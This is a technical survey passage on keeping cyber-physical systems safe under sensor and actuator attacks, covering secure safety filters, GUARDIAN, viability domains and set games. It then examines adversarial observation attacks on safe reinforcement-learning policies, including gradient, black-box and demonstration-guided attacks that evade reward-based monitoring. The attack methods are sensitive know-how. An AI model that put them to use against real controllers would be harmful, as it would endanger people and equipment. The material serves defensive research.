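The cost bounds in the previous section hold only if the filter reads the true state and its commands reach the plant unaltered. An attacker who falsifies a sensor or takes over an actuator breaks one of these conditions, so the barrier theorem no longer applies as it stands. Control engineers have extended the theorem to both cases by making the filter allow for every state or actuator command that the attack could produce.

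### A gauge that reads 1 unit too low

The cart from the earlier examples must not pass position 10, and its filter limits each step to a fifth of the remaining distance. Suppose the gauge reads 1 unit too low and the nominal controller always commands a bigger step than the filter allows. When the cart is at 9, the gauge reads 8, so the filter calculates a remaining distance of 2 and allows a step of 0.4. The cart moves to 9.4, then to 9.72, 9.98 and 10.18, and approaches 11. In the filter's log, the position approaches 10 but never passes it. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) cites published work in which biased measurements make existing filters accept unsafe commands.

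To prevent this, the designer needs a bound $E$ on the error in the state estimate $\hat x$, and a number $L$, the most that the barrier function $h$ can change when the state changes by one unit. Then

$$h(x) \ge h(\hat x) - L E$$

so the true state is safe as long as $h(\hat x)$ is at least $LE$. For the cart, $L$ is 1. With an error bound of 1, the filter has to keep the gauge reading at or below 9, which means allowing steps of at most $0.2\,(9 - \hat x)$. If the gauge reads 1 too low, the cart now approaches 10 and stops there. The error may even change from step to step. Since $\hat x$ is never below $x - 1$, the allowed step is never more than $0.2\,(10 - x)$, which is what a filter with the true position would allow.

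The cart has to stop at 9 when the gauge is correct and at 8 when the gauge reads 1 too high. If the cart must also stay above 0, it has a range of 8 instead of 10 when the gauge is correct.

In many machines, a position error also makes it uncertain how much a command will help. A car's brakes work less well on ice, for instance, and an estimator that is unsure where the car is can't tell whether it has reached the icy stretch. Write the barrier condition as $a(x) + b(x)u \ge 0$, where $b$ is the effect of the command on $h$ and $a$ is everything else. If $a$ and $b$ change by at most $L_a$ and $L_b$ per unit of error, the filter has to require

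$$a(\hat x) + b(\hat x)u \ge (L_a + L_b|u|)\,E$$

Braking harder raises both sides of the condition. Once $L_b E$ is larger than the size of $b(\hat x)$, the right side rises faster, so braking harder no longer helps to meet it. Filters of this kind, which use *measurement-robust barrier functions*, can stop working altogether when the error exceeds a certain size.

### Limiting the number of false sensors

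A bound on the error is hard to justify if an attacker can set a sensor to any value. Tan and colleagues instead assume that the attacker can falsify at most $s$ of the $p$ sensors, as does *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*. The false readings can take any value. In the second paper, the attacker also knows the whole system, including the defence, but can't change which sensors it attacks.

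The filter takes every group of $p - s$ sensors in turn and looks for states that would explain all of that group's recent readings. At least one group contains only honest sensors, so the true state is always among the states it finds. Together these states form the plausible set, and the filter applies the barrier condition to all of them:

$$h(Ax + Bu) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x) \quad \text{for every plausible } x$$

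Suppose the cart is at 9 and one of its gauges may give a false reading. The table shows what happens when the false reading is 9.8.

| Number of gauges | Readings | Plausible positions | Largest step allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.8 | Anywhere up to 10 | 0 |
| Two | 9, 9.8 | 9 and 9.8 | 0.04 |
| Three | 9, 9, 9.8 | 9 | 0.2 |

With three gauges, the attack has no effect. With two, the cart stays safe but moves at a fifth of its normal pace.

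The same pattern holds for linear systems in general when the uncorrupted sensors are noise-free. If the remaining readings determine the state no matter which $2s$ sensors are removed, the plausible set contains only the true state. If they determine it no matter which $s$ sensors are removed, the set is finite. Otherwise it may be infinite.

Tan and colleagues also account for measurement noise. Suppose each of the three gauges is accurate to within 0.1 unless tampered with, and the cart is at 9.0. The two intact gauges read 8.9 and 9.1, and the false one reads 9.3. The readings of 9.1 and 9.3 are both within 0.1 of 9.2, so 9.2 is now plausible too. Computing the exact set of plausible states could be slow, so the filter instead finds the state that best fits each group of gauges and draws a region around it. The region around 9.2 has a radius of 0.2, which is the noise bound plus the worst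 mismatch of the best fit. The filter therefore guards against a cart at 9.4 and allows a step of 0.12.

For a general linear system with limits $Hx + q \ge 0$, the amount to subtract from the barrier condition is

$$\Delta = \|H(A - (1-\gamma)I)\| \cdot \frac{\|A\|^{l}\, d_e}{m(\mathcal{O})}$$

The fraction is the error bound. The mismatch $d_e$ is 0.2 in the example, $m(\mathcal{O})$ measures how strongly the readings respond to the state, and $\|A\|^l$ allows for errors that grow as the filter carries a state estimate forward from $l$ steps ago to the present. The factor in front of the fraction measures how steeply the barrier condition changes with the state. For the cart, the whole expression equals $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$.

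### A drone inside a virtual fence

Tan and colleagues applied their filter to a drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. A drone's dynamics are nonlinear, but its autopilot already makes it follow velocity commands well, so they modeled only the horizontal motion, with a velocity that approaches the commanded velocity at a fixed rate. The filter had two copies of each horizontal position and velocity reading. It could tolerate any one false sensor, because the duplicate still gave the missing value. It couldn't tolerate some pairs of false sensors, because two can corrupt both readings of the same position, which velocity readings alone can't replace.

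They prove that the drone stays within its limits if the filter's problem is feasible at every step. They admit that feasibility is hard to verify, and that under some attacks every possible command carries a risk. When the filter finds no acceptable command, it sends a stop command.

The theorem doesn't cover this fallback, although they call it safe. In their model, a drone that receives a zero-velocity command coasts for a distance equal to its speed times its time constant. At 2 metres per second with a time constant of half a second, it coasts one metre, which could take it over the fence. The model also assumes that the autopilot holds the commanded velocity, so it leaves out attacks on the autopilot's own sensors.

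In flights with a real drone, a sensor attack led to unsafe behaviour without the secure filter, but the drone stayed safe with it. These flights show that the method can run on a real machine in real time.

### When there are too many groups to check

With eight sensors and one false, the filter has eight groups to check. With 20 sensors and five false, it has 15,504, and with 40 sensors and ten false, it has about 848 million. Finding all the plausible states is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

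*Computationally Efficient Safe Control* splits the system into parts that evolve independently and takes a majority vote on the state of each part among the sensors that can observe it. If at most $s$ sensors are false and at least $2s+1$ sensors observe each part, the correct sensors always outnumber the false ones, and the vote quickly gives the true state. With fewer sensors, the vote can be tied. For example, if four sensors observe a part and two are false, the vote may split two to two, and the filter has to keep both candidate states. If ten parts have two candidates each, there are 1,024 combinations.

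The paper's faster filter calculates a cautious bound on the barrier condition directly from the sensor data, without reconstructing the full state. One way to get this bound is to take the worst candidate for each part separately, which means checking 20 candidates instead of 1,024 combinations. But the result may combine candidates that no single attack could produce together, so the filter may reject safe commands. A second version solves a smaller part of the full problem to recover some of the lost performance. In the paper's numerical comparisons, the faster filter kept the system safe with less computation but was more conservative.

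### GUARDIAN: bounding what a camera could have seen

Voting among sensors doesn't suit a camera, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly. GUARDIAN, the filter that Rober and colleagues designed for neural state estimators, assumes that the attacker can change each reading by at most $\epsilon$. At every time step it does the following:

1. A neural network verifier calculates the range of estimates that the network could produce for any image within $\epsilon$ of the one received.
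2. GUARDIAN widens this range by the network's own error bound, which the designers find by calibration after training. The result is a box that contains the true state.
3. It checks the nominal command against a reachability function $V$, computed in advance, which is nonnegative wherever the system can still be kept safe. If $V$ would be nonnegative at the next step for every state in the box and every allowed disturbance, the command passes.
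4. Otherwise, GUARDIAN sends the command with the best worst case.

The proof requires all the endangered states in the box to share a safe direction. If the cart must stay between 0 and 10, the safe direction is backwards near 10 and forwards near 0, so a box that reaches both ends has no shared safe direction. If the box reaches only one end, a full command away from that end is at least as safe as the command the true position requires. The true state therefore stays safe even when part of the box lies beyond the limit. The proof covers systems with a single command, though some larger systems split into several of these.

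Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second along a runway whose edges were 10 metres from the centreline. The network estimated the aircraft's position from images of 8 by 16 pixels, and the attacker could change each pixel by 0.021, or about 2% of the brightness range if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with GUARDIAN, although the box extended past the edge for about 3 metres of the aircraft's path. There, the filter commanded the hardest possible right turn. Each step took about 0.032 seconds to compute, well within the 0.1 seconds available.

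In another simulation, a vehicle had to stay inside a 10-metre square and estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. Under attack, a standard reachability filter didn't keep all the trajectories safe, but GUARDIAN did. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the same attack budget caused larger errors in some parts of the square, and GUARDIAN became more conservative there.

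Another test compared GUARDIAN with three types of barrier filter that allow for estimation error but were not designed with attackers in mind. The test system had one state, which had to stay between −1 and 1. According to the sensor equation, a reading error of 0.1 can shift the estimate by about 0.4 near −1 but by only about 0.02 near 1. The filter that assumed one maximum error was equally cautious at both ends. An adaptive version was less cautious but let the state fall below −1. The measurement-robust filter, which used the same error ranges as GUARDIAN, kept the system safe but was more cautious than necessary. When the possible reading error doubled to 0.2, GUARDIAN still kept the system safe, but the measurement-robust filter's optimisation failed and the other two filters guaranteed only that the state would stay within a range wider than the safe one.

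The main weakness is the network's error bound. The verifier proves what the network would output for images close to the one received, but it doesn't prove that the output for the unaltered image is close to the truth. That depends on calibration, which can cover only a finite number of images. A runway at dusk or in rain might produce a larger error than any in the calibration set, and the box would then miss the true position even without an attack. GUARDIAN also has the same grid problem as other reachability methods.

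### A filter in front of the actuators

*Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* uses a filter just before the actuators to protect against an attacker who alters commands on the network. The filter uses no sensor readings, so false readings can't affect it. It is a fixed linear system that reshapes every command so that, in the long run, no sequence of commands within the normal range can drive the plant out of its safe set. The designer limits how much the filter may distort the commands.

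To design the filter, the method draws an ellipsoid around all the states an attacker could reach and shrinks it until it fits inside the safe set. In the paper's example, the states of two actuators have to stay below about 8, and the commands are at most 2. Each actuator follows $\dot x = -150x + 100u$, so starting from rest, its state can never pass 1.33, even without a filter. The paper nevertheless concludes that attacks are feasible without a filter, because the ellipsoid then extends beyond the safe set. The ellipsoid is only an outer bound, and the paper made it very loose by fixing one of the method's parameters at 0.5. With a value of 10, the same test would have certified the plant with no filter.

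The filter in the example passes a little under half of each command, so the plant loses more than half of its control authority in return for protection it didn't need. The safety guarantee still holds, but a designer should check whether a better bound would be enough before adding a filter.

### Healthy actuators that can cancel the hijacked ones

An attacker inside an actuator is beyond the reach of any filter, so the other actuators have to compensate. Garg, Cardenas and Sanfelice, in *Sampling-based Computation of Viability Domain to Prevent Safety Violations by Attackers*, divide the commands into secure ones, $u_s$, and vulnerable ones, $u_v$. They look for a safe set in which the secure actuators can always cope with the worst that the vulnerable ones can do. Written with the barrier function $h$, the condition at every point on the edge of the set is

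$$\min_{u_v}\,\max_{u_s}\; \dot h(x, u_s, u_v) \ge L\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ bounds the motion that the model leaves out, and $L$ is again the steepness of $h$. A set that meets the condition stays *viable* whatever the hijacked actuators do.

Suppose the cart has two motors whose movements add up, and an attacker can hijack one of them. The secure motor can move the cart by up to 0.5 per step, and outside disturbances can move it by up to 0.1. At position 10, the secure motor has to cancel both the disturbance and the hijacked motor, so the hijacked motor must not be able to move the cart by more than 0.4 per step. If it can move the cart by 0.8, the designer has to reduce its power. The limit has to be enforced by something the attacker can't change, such as the motor's size or a fuse. The reduction lowers the cart's top speed from 1.3 to 0.9 per step, even in normal operation.

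The secure motor's commands are chosen to handle the worst the other motor could do, so this defence works without an attack detector, unlike the recovery controller from Garg's 2022 paper. Garg and colleagues still use the vulnerable actuators for performance in normal operation, but never rely on them for safety.

The edge of a safe set has infinitely many points, but the method checks only a finite sample. To cover the gaps, it requires each sampled point to meet the condition by a margin equal to the distance between points times the most the condition can change per unit of distance. If the condition can change by at most 2 per unit and the points are 0.1 apart, the margin is 0.2. When the test fails, the algorithm restricts the vulnerable inputs further, adds points or shrinks the safe set.

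Garg and colleagues say this approach scales to systems with many state variables, because the smallest possible sample has only one more point than there are variables. But with so few points, neighbouring points on a sphere are more than 90 degrees apart, and few systems will have enough margin to cover that gap. The number of samples needed to keep the points close together grows exponentially with the number of variables. Reachability methods have the same problem with their grids.

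### A game over the shape of the safe set

An attacker who knows the safe set can choose the attack that works best against it. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game in which the defender first chooses the safe set. The attacker sees it and then decides how to divide a budget between parts of the system.

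The score is a signed *invariance margin*. It measures how far inside the safe set the controller can guarantee to keep the next state, measured from the nearest face, for every starting state in the set and every allowed attack. Suppose a cart has to stay between −5 and 5, and each command can move it by at most 1 and the attack by at most 0.4. From position 5, a full command back and a full push forward leave the cart at 4.4, so the margin is 0.6. If the attack can move the cart by 1.3, the cart ends up at 5.3 and the margin is −0.3. The size of a negative margin is how far the attack can force the cart past the limit in one step. Moving the limits out by 0.3 would not solve the problem, because from 5.3 the attack can push the cart on to 5.6.

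The paper solves the game exactly, even though both players have infinitely many options. As long as the safe set and the attack set keep the same basic shape, the margin is a concave function of the attacker's choice. A concave function reaches its minimum at a corner, so the defender needs to check only a finite number of attacks. For each basic shape of the safe set, a single linear program finds the best set against all of those attacks at once. The attacks must be considered together, not separately, because the defender has to commit to one set before the attacker chooses.

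The example is a simplified model of a power grid in which a generator and a battery keep the frequency within 0.2 Hz of its target. The attacker can use the whole budget to disturb either the frequency or the mechanical power, or split it between the two.

| What the controller knows before it acts | Best box | Best set of either shape |
|---|---|---|
| The current disturbance and attack | 0.4786 | 0.6436 |
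| Neither | 0.1597 | 0.1597 |

If the controller can anticipate the attack, cutting the corners off the box improves the margin by about a third. If it can't, the margin falls by three quarters, and changing the box's shape doesn't help. The smaller margin, about 0.03 Hz on the frequency limit, is more realistic for a hidden attack.

Even that figure assumes that the controller has access to how the attacker has divided the budget. The paper notes that a controller designed before the attacker chooses might have a smaller margin. Athanasopoulos and colleagues describe their example as false data injection, but their equations add the attack to the next state, and the controller always receives the exact current state. The certificate therefore covers pushes and hijacked actuators but not false readings. Because the largest margin may come from a very small safe set, the paper also offers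 a version that finds the largest safe set with a required margin.

### Keeping five households at 230 volts

In a neighbourhood with many solar panels, the inverters that connect them to the grid can also help control the voltage. Each inverter measures the local voltage and adjusts its *reactive power*, the part of the electrical flow that delivers no net energy but affects the voltage. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (Pantazis, Boelen and Chong, 2026) proves safety for such a network when an attacker falsifies voltage readings and alters inverter outputs at the same time.

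The certificate has three parts. One proves that the reactive power commands stay inside an ellipsoid whatever the attacker does within a stated budget. Because the attacker changes the commands on their way to the network, the other two prove that the altered outputs stay within the inverters' capacity and that every customer's voltage stays within its limits. Once one number is fixed, finding all three proofs together is a convex problem, so the designer tries different values of that number until a computer finds a solution.

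In the example, the voltages at five customers must stay within 5% of 230 volts (218.5 to 241.5 volts). The attacker can halve each inverter's command and add an offset of up to 70% of the inverter's capacity. The search found a certificate. In a 20-second simulation of one attack, all voltages and outputs stayed within their limits, as the proof requires.

All the offsets on inverters and sensors share one budget, so the attacker can reach 70% at only one inverter at a time. If the attacker spreads the budget evenly over the five inverters and leaves the sensors alone, each offset is about 31% of capacity. The certificate doesn't cover a stronger attacker who runs all five inverters at full capacity in the wrong direction. Based on the published network data, that attack would bring the last customer down to about 215.7 volts, below the limit, under the worst allowed load.

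When the search finds no certificate, the network may still be safe, as Pantazis and colleagues state. The actuator filter example shows why this matters. The proof may have failed only because the ellipsoid was too crude.

### When the assumed attack is too weak

An attacker may exceed the bound that a proof assumes, and the consequences depend on the type of bound. If the cart's filter allows for a gauge error of 1 and the real error is 1.5, the gauge reading settles at 9 and the cart at 10.5. The cart passes its limit of 10 by 0.5, the amount by which the designer underestimated the error.

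A limit on the number of false sensors can fail much more suddenly. Suppose the cart has three gauges, the filter assumes that at most one is false, and the attacker controls two. The cart is at 9.5, but both false gauges read 5. Because only those two readings match, the filter rejects the accurate gauge and allows a step of 1, which takes the cart to 10.5. The readings are consistent with one false gauge, so the filter detects no problem. If the two false gauges gave different readings, no pair would match, and the filter could at least raise an alarm.

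For cameras, the form of the limit on an attacker's changes matters as much as its size. GUARDIAN's limit of 0.021 per pixel doesn't cover an attacker who puts an object on the runway, because the object changes some pixels completely, even though the change to the image as a whole may be small.

### When the plausible set is too large

Setting the limit very high can leave the filter with no acceptable command. Suppose the cart has to stay between 0 and 10 and the gauge may be wrong by 6. With a reading of 5, the cart could be anywhere from −1 to 11. The filter then requires a step back of at least 0.2 in case the cart is at 11 and a step forward of at least 0.2 in case it is at −1, and no command can do both.

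The filter can avoid this deadlock. If the cart started inside its limits and every command so far was safe, it can't be at −1 or 11. Once the filter rules out those positions, standing still is an acceptable command. A machine that can't stand still, such as an aircraft in flight, may have no safe command left.

An attacker can also worsen performance by making the filter block safe movements. Suppose the cart has two gauges, one of them false, and has to travel from 2 to 9. The attacker makes the false gauge read 10. Position 10 is then plausible, so the filter allows no forward movement, and the cart stays at 2 without breaking any limit. If the performance penalty is the squared distance from the target, the attack adds 49 at every step.

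The jump from 2 to 10 shows at first that the gauge is false, because no command could have moved the cart that far. But the filter of Tan and colleagues uses only a window of recent readings, so once the jump has left that window, both gauges look equally credible again. A filter that kept a permanent list of sensors it had found to be false could keep ignoring this one. A third gauge would also solve the problem, because the two correct readings would then form a majority.

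## Simulation experiments: attacks on policies trained to respect constraints

The filters in the previous section tolerate false readings because their designers built an error bound into the proof. Safe reinforcement learning usually produces a policy with no such bound, trained on true observations to keep its violation score low. Researchers have tested in simulation how these policies behave when an attacker slightly alters the observations.

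### What the training constraint covers

Safe reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward among those whose expected violation score, $J_c(\pi)$, is at most $d$. Researchers model this problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each command moves the plant to a new state with some probability.

An attacker replaces the observation $x$ with $\nu(x)$, where $\nu$ is any rule that stays within the perturbation budget. The plant still moves according to its true state, but it receives the command $\pi(\nu(x))$, so it is in effect controlled by the combined policy $\pi \circ \nu$. Training limited the violation score $J_c(\pi)$ of the original policy but not that of the combined policy, which may issue commands that the original policy never tried in those states.

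Suppose the cart from the earlier sections earns more reward the further forward it stands, and every step spent beyond 10 counts as a violation. Training might produce a policy that drives to 9.9 and stays there with no violations, using the command $u = 0.5\,(9.9 - \hat x)$, where $\hat x$ is the position reading. An attacker who lowers every reading by 0.2 makes the cart settle at 10.1 instead, where it keeps violating the constraint for as long as the attack lasts.

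This kind of training rewards policies that stop just short of the limit. Liu and colleagues prove that if a tempting policy exists, the best policy uses its whole allowance of violations. Suppose the allowance is 5 and the policy thought to be best averages 2 violations. Running a tempting policy that averages 62 violations in 5% of episodes, and the first policy in the rest, brings the average to 5 and earns more reward, so the first policy wasn't the best. The proof assumes that policies can randomise in this way. In the experiments, the trained policies averaged between 0 and 4.6 violations against a limit of 5, so most committed fewer violations than the theory predicts.

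### Three attacks with the same budget

Liu and colleagues compare attacks that have the same budget but maximise different things. The *maximum-violation* attack, which they call "maximum cost", is designed to raise the violation score. The *maximum-reward* attack is designed to make the policy do its task better. The *maximum-action-change* attack, which earlier researchers designed for ordinary reinforcement learning, moves the commands as far as possible from those the policy would otherwise have issued.

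The attacks on violations and reward use *critics*, networks that predict the future violation score or reward after a given command. The attacker computes how the prediction changes with the observation, then shifts the observation to increase the prediction, in up to 200 small steps that together take less than 10 milliseconds. The method is the same as the gradient attack on the battery's forecast, except that a neural network replaces the optimiser. The attacker needs full access to the policy and its critics.

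In the cart example, lowering the reading by 0.2 shifts the command forwards by 0.1, and raising it by 0.2 shifts the command backwards by 0.1. The two shifts are equally large, so the maximum-action-change attack does not favour the dangerous one. The maximum-violation attack lowers the reading. The maximum-reward attack does too, because the reward is higher further forward. An attacker trying to reduce the reward would instead raise the reading, and the cart would wait safely at 9.7.

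Any policy that earns more reward than the best policy within the constraint limit, called a tempting policy, must violate the constraint. The maximum-reward attack is therefore certain to cause violations if it raises the reward above that level, but violations are not guaranteed below it.

### Results on cars, drones and ants

Liu and colleagues tested the attacks on a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the Run task, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and commits a violation if it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle wider than the region it may occupy. The attack budget allowed changes of up to 0.05 in each observation coordinate for cars and 0.025 for drones and ants. The table gives average violation scores over 50 episodes for each of five training runs.

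| Task (steps per episode) | No attack | Random noise | Max. action change | Max. violation | Max. reward | Reward before and under max.-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run (200) | 0.2 | 17 | 0.04 | 184 | 184 | 561 → 625 |
| Drone-Run (100) | 0 | 21 | 48 | 79 | 79 | 346 → 359 |
| Ant-Run (200) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 66 | 121 | 703 → 714 |
| Car-Circle (300) | 1.3 | 30 | 4.9 | 39 | 89 | 447 → 296 |
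| Drone-Circle (300) | 4.6 | 14 | 42 | 24 | 20 | 707 → 122 |
| Ant-Circle (300) | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 67 | 81 | 187 → 232 |

In Car-Run, the car broke its constraint for almost the whole episode while its reward rose by 11%, so it was probably speeding. An operator who watched only task performance would have noticed nothing wrong in this task or in the three others where reward rose. But reward fell by a third in Car-Circle and by more than four-fifths in Drone-Circle. Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if reward doesn't fall, so by their definition the maximum-reward attack was not stealthy in these two tasks.

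In Ant-Run, the maximum-violation attack produced 66 violations, while the maximum-reward attack produced 121 on the same policies, so the first attack didn't find the maximum. One likely reason is that its critic is an approximation and predicts what will happen if the policy receives true observations from the next step on. Scores like these are therefore lower bounds on how vulnerable a policy is.

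Maximum action change was poor at causing constraint violations on the cars, where random noise did more damage, but it was the strongest attack in Drone-Circle. A variant applied only in the riskiest tenth of states did better than the original in three tasks and worse in the other three. Minimising reward caused hardly any violations, with an average score of at most 1.2 in each of the four tasks where Liu and colleagues tried it.

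They found that violation scores generally rose with the budget, except under maximum action change. They also derived an upper bound on the score from the budget and from how sharply the policy's commands respond to its observations. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in training, the bound is informative only if an attack can shift the probabilities of the policy's commands by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. For larger shifts, the bound is higher than the score of a policy that breaks the constraint at every step.

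### Training against the attack

Liu and colleagues defend the policy by attacking it during training, so that it must stay within the limit even on the trajectories the attacker causes. They increase the attacker's budget gradually, because a strong attacker at the start would stop the policy from exploring. The table shows policies trained against the maximum-reward attack. Each score is the worse result under the maximum-violation and maximum-reward attacks.

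| Task | Score, standard training | Score, adversarial training | Reward lost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone-Run | 79 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant-Run | 121 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car-Circle | 89 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone-Circle | 24 | 6.8 | 49% |
| Ant-Circle | 81 | 5.7 | 34% |

This training greatly improves safety, but it reduces performance even when nobody is attacking, as does the constraint margin that a cautious filter reserves. The scores still exceed the limit of 5 in three tasks. In Drone-Circle, the maximum-action-change attack, which was not used in this training, raised the score to 12.

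Liu and colleagues point out that a policy that meets its limit under the maximum-violation attack must meet it under every attack within the budget. This holds if the attack finds the exact maximum, but the Ant-Run results show that the gradient search can fall far short of it, so a policy that passes the test in practice may still exceed its limit under another attack.

They also tried *regularisation*, which penalises the policy during training when small changes in its observation cause large changes in its commands. This reduced the Car-Run score to about 14 but left most other tasks about as vulnerable as before, or more so. The cart example suggests why smoothness may not be enough. Halving the policy's response, so that $u = 0.25\,(9.9 - \hat x)$, makes the cart drift more slowly, but it still settles at 10.1 under the same attack.

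### How much an attacker has to know

Liu's strongest attackers need access to the victim's policy and critics. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) varies what the attacker knows. The attacker always knows the safety rule, which is written in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements such as "always stay at least 1 metre from the hazard". The logic assigns each trajectory a number, positive if the trajectory meets the rule and negative if it breaks the rule.

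The attacker first chooses a harmful command, then searches for a false observation that makes the policy issue a similar command. An attacker who has a model of the plant can compute the harmful command directly. Otherwise, the attacker reverses the safety constraint to "eventually enter the hazard" and trains a policy to achieve that. If the victim's policy is also unknown, the attacker trains a substitute on the same task and uses it to search for the false observation.

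Jiang and colleagues measure the share of 500 runs in which the system broke its rule, which was below 2% without an attack in the two tasks below. At the largest budget, 0.15, the results were:

| What the attacker knows besides the rule | PointGoal (reach a goal, avoid hazards) | CarCircle (drive in a circle, avoid walls) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and plant model | 74.6% | 90.4% |
| Policy only | 62.4% | 32.6% |
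| Plant model only | 52.0% | 26.8% |
| Neither | 38.6% | 19.2% |

Three attacks designed to reduce reward or change actions caused violations in at most 17% of runs on these tasks. Jiang and colleagues state as a theorem that their attack is superior to one that reduces reward, but their proof shows only that the two attacks have different targets. They rely on the experiments to show that theirs is superior.

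Jiang and colleagues' no-access attack compares less favourably with the maximum-violation attack. They gave the maximum-violation attack a substitute critic, so that it too needed no access to the victim, and ran both attacks on policies from four training algorithms. The maximum-violation attack caused more violations in 31 of 32 comparisons. On CarCircle at the largest budget, its violation rates were 47% to 54%, against 18% to 22% for their own attack.

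The reasoning behind tempting a policy with higher reward does not apply in their test on a cart that balances a pole, because letting the pole fall both ends the task and breaks the safety rule. An attack that reduced reward broke the rule in every run at a budget of 0.03, while the rule-reversing attack broke it in 46% of runs.

### An attack built from recordings of safe behaviour

An attacker may have neither the rule nor the policy. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, start from 20 recorded episodes in which a controller does its task safely. The attacker also needs a simulator of the task, including its reward, and uses these to train three models:

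1. The **recovered constraint** $\hat c$ is a network that learns to output −1 for states in the recordings and +1 for states that the attacker's own policy visits. It receives no safety labels, so strictly speaking it measures how unlike the safe recordings a state is.
2. The **surrogate policy** $\pi_s$ is the attacker's own policy. It learns to earn the task reward while avoiding states to which $\hat c$ gives a high score. Training alternates between this policy and the recovered constraint for two rounds of 6,000 steps.
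3. The **dynamics model** $f$ predicts the next observation from the current observation and command. The attacker fits it to the recordings alone.

During the attack, the attacker reads the true observation $o$ and searches for the change $\delta$, within the budget, that solves

$$\max_\delta \; \hat c\big(f(o,\, \pi_s(o+\delta))\big)$$

In this expression, the surrogate maps the false observation to a command, the dynamics model predicts where that command would take the system, and the outermost function scores how unsafe the result looks. The dynamics model receives the true $o$ because the plant is in that state. After 25 gradient steps, the attacker passes $o + \delta$ to the victim and repeats the search at the next control step.

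The surrogate doesn't have to match the victim closely. If the cart's surrogate uses $0.3\,(9.9 - \hat x)$ where the victim uses $0.5\,(9.9 - \hat x)$, it predicts the wrong speed but still correctly predicts that lowering the reading moves the cart towards the limit.

Fan and colleagues attacked five victims, using three budgets for each. Four of the victims performed different tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, the set of simulated tasks that Liu and colleagues used, and the fifth drove on one road map in the simulator MetaDrive.

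| Task | Budgets | Score, no attack | Score, smallest budget | Score, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.05–0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.05–0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.01–0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.05–0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003–0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

The attack beat both baselines with equal access, which were two kinds of random noise, in 12 of the 15 conditions. These are weak baselines, yet the attack failed to beat both on CarRun at the smallest budget and on DroneRun at the two smaller budgets. In 7 of the 12 conditions, it also beat both the maximum-violation and maximum-reward attacks, which had access to the victim's critics. That comparison excludes the action-change attacks that use the victim's own policy.

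On MetaDrive, reward stayed within 4% of normal while violations rose, so a performance monitor would probably have missed the attack. On DroneRun, reward was 1,137 without an attack and rose from 829 to 964 as the attack budget grew. An operator who knew the normal figure would therefore have seen a drop of at least 15%, although Fan and colleagues say a monitor would probably have missed this attack too.

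To test whether the recovered constraint matters, Fan and colleagues trained a second version on shuffled labels and ran attacks with both, using the victim's gradients. On CarCircle, the attack scored 101 with the real constraint and 53 with the shuffled one, while random noise scored 39. On DroneRun, the scores were 267, 84 and 129. The recovered constraint therefore contributes to the attack. Attacks based on simpler measures of how far a state lies from the recordings also worked, but were weaker in 9 of the 12 Bullet conditions.

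Attacks built from another policy's recordings did about as much damage as attacks built from the victim's own, with a median ratio of 1.03 across 11 pairs of independently trained policies. Keeping one controller's logs secret is therefore little protection if recordings of a similar controller are public. In the same experiment, attacks built from the victim's own recordings beat random noise in only 19 of 33 conditions, which suggests that the headline result was somewhat lucky.

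### The same attack on a small robot

Fan and colleagues also ran the attack on a ROSMASTER R2, a small mobile robot driving round an indoor track. The policy takes 130 numbers as input: 128 that summarise the camera image, plus the robot's forward speed and turning rate. The attacker could change each number by up to 0.1. This models someone who has broken into the perception software, and the experiment did not include attempts to fool the camera itself.

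| Attack | What it uses from the victim | Runs that ended off the track |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 |
| Random noise | Nothing | 0 of 5 |
| Demonstration-guided | Recordings | 17 of 19 |
| Max. action change through the surrogate, two versions | Recordings | 10 of 25 |
| Max. violation | Critic | 3 of 10 |
| Demonstration-guided, with the victim's gradients | Recordings and policy | 5 of 5 |
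| Max. action change, with the victim's gradients | Policy | 5 of 5 |

The maximum action change attack did well here when it could use the victim's policy. This may be because the track is narrow, so a large steering error in either direction takes the robot off the track, whereas the cart is in danger in only one direction.

The violation score averaged 65% of each 300-step run under attack, compared with 9% without an attack. Most of the 65% came from leaving the track, because Fan and colleagues count every step not driven after an exit as a violation. The median run under attack lasted 93 steps, so the undriven steps alone give it a score of 69%. The constraint in training was a speed limit, and only the reward discouraged leaving the track. The robot test is therefore stronger evidence that the attack can cause an accident than that it makes a policy violate the constraint it was trained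 to respect.

### Which defences held

Fan and colleagues attacked defended policies that Liu's group had released. At a budget of 0.10, the scores were:

| How the victim was trained | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against the maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Against the maximum-violation attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
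| Regularised with the action-change attack | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularised with the maximum-violation attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

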